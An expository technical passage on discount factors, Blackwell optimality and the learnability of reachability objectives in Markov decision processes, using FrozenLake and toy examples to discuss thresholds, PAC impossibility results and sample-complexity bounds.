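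*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls this threshold the *Blackwell discount factor* and proves that every finite MDP has one. At any discount factor above the threshold, a strategy with the highest discounted value is Blackwell-optimal. If the threshold is known, an ordinary program for discounted problems can therefore find a quickest safest strategy.

On the standard 4x4 lake, the threshold is about 0.978. Below it, the best discounted strategy changes its move in cell 2. At 0.95, for example, the agent presses left there instead of up, so it may slip down into cell 6 and continue towards the goal instead of drifting back along the top row. This lowers the chance of winning from the start from 14/17, about 82.4%, to 32/41, about 78.0%. The average number of steps in a successful game falls from 49.0 to 43.6. At 0.99, the best discounted strategy is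 the quickest of the safest strategies.

*Frozenlake benchmark*, an official Gymnasium tutorial by Pierré, uses a discount factor of 0.95. This does no harm there because slipping is turned off. Without slipping, a shortest path that avoids the holes is both safest and quickest, so every discount factor between 0 and 1 leads to it. On the slippery 4x4 lake, someone who used 0.95 would miss about 4 wins in every 100 games, even if they calculated the best policy for that discount factor exactly.

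The threshold can be very close to 1 when a tiny gain in safety takes a long time. On the 8x8 lake with a success rate of 0.999999, an agent can avoid a risk of about one in a million by waiting for slips in the two cells of the right-hand column that lie beside holes, but this takes about 6 million steps on average. The wait is worthwhile only if a win is worth at least about 6 trillion steps, so $1-\gamma$ must be below about $1.7\times10^{-13}$. Complete certainty requires a discount factor even closer to 1, because the agent must also rule out combinations of several slips. Computers normally store numbers with about 16 significant digits, which leaves few digits for comparing values at such a discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that if $\gamma$ is too close to 1, rounding can hide the differences that should break the ties.

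Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study how close to 1 the discount factor $\gamma$ may have to be in general in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. In one of their examples, a player can stay in place for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to try to get through a chain of states. Each link succeeds with probability 1/10, and a failure sends the player back to the beginning. The last state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With ten states in total, trying is better only if $1-\gamma$ is below about one in a billion, and each additional state makes this threshold ten times smaller.

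They also give a guarantee for any model with $n$ states, whole-number rewards of at most $W$ and probabilities that are all multiples of $1/M$. The discount factor is certainly close enough to 1 if

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}<\frac{1}{4WM^{\,n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor}}.$$

We can describe the 4x4 lake with 13 states: the 11 cells where the agent moves, the goal, and one state for a finished game. With $M=3$ and $W=1$, the guarantee requires $1-\gamma$ to be below about one in 7.3 billion, but anything below about one in 46 is enough. The general bound is so strict because it has to cover the worst model of each size, and most models don't need $\gamma$ nearly so close to 1.

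Choosing a discount factor $\gamma$ very close to 1 as a precaution greatly increases the computation needed. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the effort of solving a discounted problem grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and for some methods that learn without knowing the probabilities, with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies $1/(1-\gamma)$ by 100 and its cube by a million.

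Ayoub and colleagues instead look for a discount factor by trial. They train language models to solve mathematics problems, where a correct answer is the goal and each token (a word or part of a word) of written reasoning is a step. They lower $\gamma$ as far as they can without reducing accuracy in training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5 7B kept its accuracy of 91.1% while its average answer shrank from 218 tokens to 170.

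This test compares a strategy only with the others that training finds, so it cannot show that the discount factor is above the threshold. Accuracy sometimes fell on new problems. On a set of olympiad problems, for example, the model Phi-4 wrote a third less, but its accuracy dropped from 36.9% to 35.7%. When the researchers tried a range of discount factors on a smaller model, lower ones reliably shortened the answers but could make them less accurate.

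## What slow strategies cost a learner

Every calculation so far assumes that the transition probabilities are known. In reinforcement learning, a program is given the states, the actions and the starting state, but not the probabilities, and has to find a good strategy by trial and error. It can take actions in a simulator or on a real robot, record where each one leads, and return to the start at any time. Each action counts as one sample. If the safest strategies are slow, the program may need a very large number of samples before it has any evidence that they work.

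### A guarantee that no learner can give

Researchers usually ask for a guarantee called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After $N$ samples, the learner must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a strategy whose chance of success is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner isn't given them and so couldn't determine when to stop.

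No algorithm gives this guarantee for reaching a goal without a time limit. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* for a family of goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with terms such as "eventually" and "always". Their proof uses two worlds that look alike, each with two buttons. Each press ends the game with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. In world A, button 1 ends the game at the goal and button 2 ends it in a dead end. In world B, the buttons are swapped. An agent that always presses the correct button is certain to reach the goal.

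Until a press ends the game, the learner has no information about which world it is in, and $N$ presses may all do nothing with probability $(1-p)^N$. It then has to return the same strategy in both worlds. Whatever that strategy is, its chances of success in A and B add up to 1, because the button that wins in one world loses in the other and both end the game equally often. It can therefore be within $\varepsilon<1/2$ of the best chance in only one of them. In at least one world, the learner fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$, so it needs

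$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$, this is 161 samples if $p=0.01$ and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be any number above zero, no fixed $N$ is enough for every $p$. Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms on this pair of worlds. As they lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed to find a near-best strategy in 90% of attempts rose steeply.

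Suppose a learner must choose between Wait and Dash. It knows that Dash succeeds with probability 0.95, and it has tried Wait 10,000 times without anything happening. If Wait never leads to the goal, the learner's best chance of reaching it is 0.95. If each Wait has a one-in-a-million chance of leading there, the best chance is 1, yet the learner would still see nothing happen in 10,000 tries 99% of the time. It can hedge by waiting a long time and then dashing, but no fixed number of waits is large enough for every possible probability that Wait succeeds.

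More accurate estimates do not solve the problem. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two waiting spots. The agent can stay at the first or move to the second, from which it cannot return. At one spot it reaches the goal with probability $x$ per step, and at the other it waits forever. Swapping the two spots changes each transition probability by only $x$, which can be arbitrarily small. But an agent that moves at once is certain to reach the goal eventually in one case and never reaches it in the other.

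Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) use the same sensitivity in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for avoiding a hazard forever. They note that the proof can be adapted to reaching a goal.

Yang and colleagues prove that a goal in this language is learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has succeeded. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "reach the goal eventually" is not. Gymnasium's step limits make the standard lakes learnable, but the learner then finds the best strategy for the deadline rather than the safest one.

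PAC algorithms also exist for discounted rewards, but discounted rewards are guaranteed to favour a safest strategy only if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

Extra information, such as a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability, can restore the guarantee. On the standard lakes, each slip has probability 1/3. After a learner has pressed the same direction in the same cell 20 times, the probability that a given possible outcome has not occurred is at most $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.0003. A learner that knows the slip probability can then treat unseen outcomes as impossible with little risk of error.

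### One number that makes the problem learnable

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, use a different piece of information, the *expected conditional distance*. It is the smallest expected time to the goal among the safest strategies. They describe it in words as the expected length of successful runs, but their formal definition counts a failed run as 0 steps and averages over all runs:

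$$L=\min_{\sigma\text{ safest}}\mathbb{E}_\sigma[\,T\,;\,T<\infty\,].$$

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) averages over successful runs only. For a single agent, this gives the expected number of steps to the goal, given that the agent reaches it, under the quickest of the safest strategies. The 2024 figure is the 2026 figure multiplied by the best possible chance of reaching the goal. On the 4x4 lake, the 2024 figure is about 40.3 and the 2026 figure is about 49.0.

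The same strategy minimises both distances, since all safest strategies have the same chance of success. The two distances can still differ greatly when the goal is hard to reach. If the best chance is one in a thousand and a successful run takes 1,000 steps, the distance is 1 by the 2024 definition and 1,000 by the 2026 one.

The distance is useful because it limits how much a deadline can cost. Take a safest strategy with distance $L$ and stop it after $n$ steps. This loses only the runs that would have succeeded later, and each of them adds more than $n$ steps to the total that $L$ averages. Hence

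$$L\;\ge\;n\cdot\mathbb{P}(n<T<\infty),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{P}(n<T<\infty)\;\le\;\frac{L}{n}.$$

This is Markov's inequality. With $n=L/\varepsilon$, the loss is at most $\varepsilon$. The bound also holds with the 2026 distance, which is never smaller. A learner that knows $L$ can therefore replace "eventually" with a deadline of $L/\varepsilon$ steps, and goals with a deadline are learnable.

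The bound is loose. On the 4x4 lake with a limit of 100 steps, it allows a loss of about 0.40, but the best chance drops by only about 0.08. An agent that always waits has a distance of 100 steps, so for a tolerance of 0.01 the bound gives a deadline of 10,000 steps, although 459 are enough.

A bound that uses only the average time must also hold for strategies whose times vary widely. Suppose a strategy reaches the goal in one step in 99% of runs and in exactly 10,000 steps in the rest. Its average is about 101 steps, but a deadline of 9,999 steps lowers its chance of reaching the goal from 100% to 99%.

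Knowing the distance from every cell gives a better bound. On the 4x4 lake, successful runs of the quickest safest strategy take at most 67 more steps on average from any cell. By Markov's inequality, at least half of the successful runs still under way at any point finish within the next 134 steps. After seven such periods (938 steps), fewer than one successful run in 100 is still under way. It takes about 4,035 steps to guarantee this with the bound based on $L$ alone. A learner that starts without the probabilities does not know these distances.

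### What if the user guesses too low?

Svoboda and colleagues stress that the user can supply the distance, $\ell$, without knowing anything about the environment. The guarantee applies only to strategies whose distance is at most $\ell$. If $\ell$ is at least the true distance $L$, a near-best strategy in this group is also near-best overall. If $\ell$ is smaller than $L$, the learner may meet the guarantee and still return a strategy that is less safe than the best one.

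In the example with Wait and Dash, a user who sets $\ell=50$ rules out waiting indefinitely, because that strategy has a distance of 100. The best remaining strategies win about 98% of games instead of all of them. The user can't tell from the result that a larger $\ell$ would have given a safer strategy. The method avoids assumptions about the environment by guaranteeing less when $\ell$ is too small, so a user who wants the best possible chance of winning still has to know, or guess, how slow the safest strategies are.

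The planning algorithm also allows the agent to give up at any time. Failed runs count as 0 steps, so giving up lowers a strategy's distance. Other averages over successful runs create the same incentive to fail.

### Why the number of mistakes grows with the distance

The distance can be enormous even in a small model. Svoboda and colleagues describe a chain of $n$ states in which the agent has no choices. Each step moves it forward with probability $p$ and sends it back to the start otherwise. Let $d_k$ be the average time to get $k$ places from the start. Each attempt at the last of these places takes $d_{k-1}$ steps to set up and one step to make, and $1/p$ attempts are needed on average, so

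$$d_k=\frac{d_{k-1}+1}{p},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d_{n-1}=\frac1p+\frac1{p^2}+\dots+\frac1{p^{\,n-1}}\;\ge\;p^{-(n-1)}.$$

With $p=1/12$ and six states, a robot that needs five slips in a row and returns to the beginning after every miss takes 271,452 steps on average. With $p=1/10$ and ten states, it needs nine slips in a row and takes more than 1.1 billion steps on average.

To show how this hurts a learner, Svoboda and colleagues put a choice at the end of a slow chain. The agent takes $\ell-1$ steps on average to reach a state with two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a dead end. A coin toss decides which is which. One visit is enough to find out, but until then the learner can only guess.

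They count mistakes by having the learner name its current best strategy after every step. Each strategy that is not within $\varepsilon$ of the best is a mistake. For any $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, every learning algorithm has a probability of at least $\delta$ of making at least

$$\tfrac12(1-2\delta)(\ell-2)$$

mistakes. If the distance is 10,002 steps, for example, any learner has at least a 10% chance of making 4,000 mistakes or more.

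The proof first shows that, with probability at least $2\delta$, the agent takes more than $(1-2\delta)(\ell-2)$ steps to reach the choice. Otherwise its average time would be too short, even if it had to start again after every miss. The learner's guesses before the agent reaches the choice are independent of the coin toss, so with probability at least 1/2 at least half of them are wrong. The result holds even if the learner knows which transitions are possible and that only one state offers a choice.

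### What the 2024 algorithm needs

The algorithm of Svoboda and colleagues first builds an estimated model. It tries each action many times in the initial state. Then it looks for an unexplored state that some strategy can reach within $6\ell/\varepsilon$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon/(7n)$, where $n$ is now the number of states in the model. It explores that state in the same way and continues until no such state is left. The learner can ignore the remaining states because any strategy that often reaches the goal through them would have a distance above $\ell$.

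It then plans in the estimated model with a deadline of $12\ell/\varepsilon$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best chance among strategies with distance at most $\ell$. The expected number of samples is at most of the order of

$$\frac{n^6\,|A|\,\ell^3}{\varepsilon^6}\,\log\frac{n^2|A|}{\delta}\,\log\frac{n|A|\ell}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

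This bound is polynomial in every quantity, including the distance, but it is far too large to be practical. For the 4x4 lake with 16 states, four actions, a distance of 40 and a tolerance of 0.1, the first fraction alone is about $4\times10^{18}$. The lower bound grows linearly with the distance and the upper bound with its cube, so the true growth rate is still unknown. The paper has no experiments.

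### Slow strategies in two-player games

Asadi and colleagues extend the distance to games in which one player, Max, tries to reach a target and the other, Min, tries to stop Max. They needed a new definition because several natural ones give a number too small to set a safe deadline.

In one example, Max moves first and can either take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good, or hand the move to Min. Min can then take a gamble that lets Max win with probability 0.8, or delay, which lets Max win with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing. Without a time limit, always delaying is a mistake for Min, because Max eventually wins with certainty. With fewer than 1,609 steps left, delaying is Min's best move.

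Asadi and colleagues list five plausible definitions of the distance, all of which give at most 2 here. One lets Max choose the quickest strategy instead of the safest, so Max gambles at once and the game ends in one step. Another considers only strategies that are optimal for Min in the unlimited game, which rules out delaying forever. A learner that used either of these distances to set its deadline could conclude that Min should delay.

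Under the adopted definition, each strategy of Min is assigned the shortest average time to the target, over successful runs, among Max's safest replies. The distance is the largest of these times. If Min always delays, Max's safest reply is to hand over the move and wait, which takes $1+1{,}000=1{,}001$ steps on average.

With this distance, both players can learn near-best strategies without sharing an algorithm or seeing each other's states and actions. They have to cooperate during training, because neither would learn anything if Min ended every practice game immediately with a useless move. Each player works backwards from the deadline and tests which action is best at each step. The number of samples grows with the seventh power of the distance and the tenth power of $1/\varepsilon$, so a slow game needs even more samples than the 2024 bound for a single agent suggests.

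### Finding the best strategy without knowing it

A learner can also do without any extra information if no one needs to know in advance when it will finish. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that works in stages. In stage $k$, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least $1/2^k$. If that is true, it collects enough samples to find a strategy within $1/2^k$ of the best, with a failure probability of $1/2^k$.

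The assumption is true from some stage onwards. The learner considers only memoryless strategies without coin tosses, and a finite model has finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best chance and the next best. Once $1/2^k$ is smaller than this gap, any strategy within the tolerance is exactly optimal. In the world with two buttons and $p$ at one in a million, this happens at stage 20. The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some point on the learner returns only safest strategies.

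This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the learner can never determine whether it has got that far. On the 4x4 lake, pressing left in cell 2 instead of up lowers the chance of winning from 14/17 to 32/41, so the gap is at most 0.043 and the proof can guarantee the best strategy no earlier than stage 5. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the gap of about one in $10^{109}$ for a lake of this size, which would delay the guarantee until stage 363.

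A practical version was tested on nine standard benchmark models, with ten runs of up to 36 hours on each. The learned strategy's chance of success typically stopped changing at stage 2. On one benchmark, the dining philosophers problem, the learner found a best strategy long before it could show that no better one existed, because the upper and lower bounds on the best chance of success only began to converge around stage 16.

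Chang and Bansal ran the same program with a 36-hour limit and found that its bounds had not converged on seven of the nine benchmarks. The midpoint of the bounds was off by 2 to 12 percentage points. They compared the program with their own learner, Quasar, which stores one number for each state and action and never estimates the transition probabilities. After each step, Quasar moves the number for the action it took towards the highest number in the next state.

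Their proof that Quasar converges requires a model without end components other than finished games. If $T_{\max}$ is the longest average time that any strategy can make a game last, one exact round of updates multiplies a weighted measure of the error by at most

$$1-\frac{1}{T_{\max}}.$$

In a discounted problem, the discount factor has this role. For Wait, Dash and Quit, $T_{\max}=100$ and the factor is 0.99. If Wait worked only once in a million steps, the factor would be 0.999999. The factor depends on the slowest strategy available, not on the quickest of the safest ones, so an action that no sensible agent would take can still weaken the guarantee.

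A version of Quasar that updates each game backwards from its end needed only 5 to 215 samples on the six benchmarks where the best strategy is certain to succeed. These cases favour the method because it completely replaces the old number the first time it tries an action, so after one successful game it records a 1 for every newly tried action along the path. It would also record a 1 for Dash after a first success, and would need further tries to correct this towards the true chance of 0.95. On a benchmark where the best chance is 0.5, the same program needed about 10 million samples.
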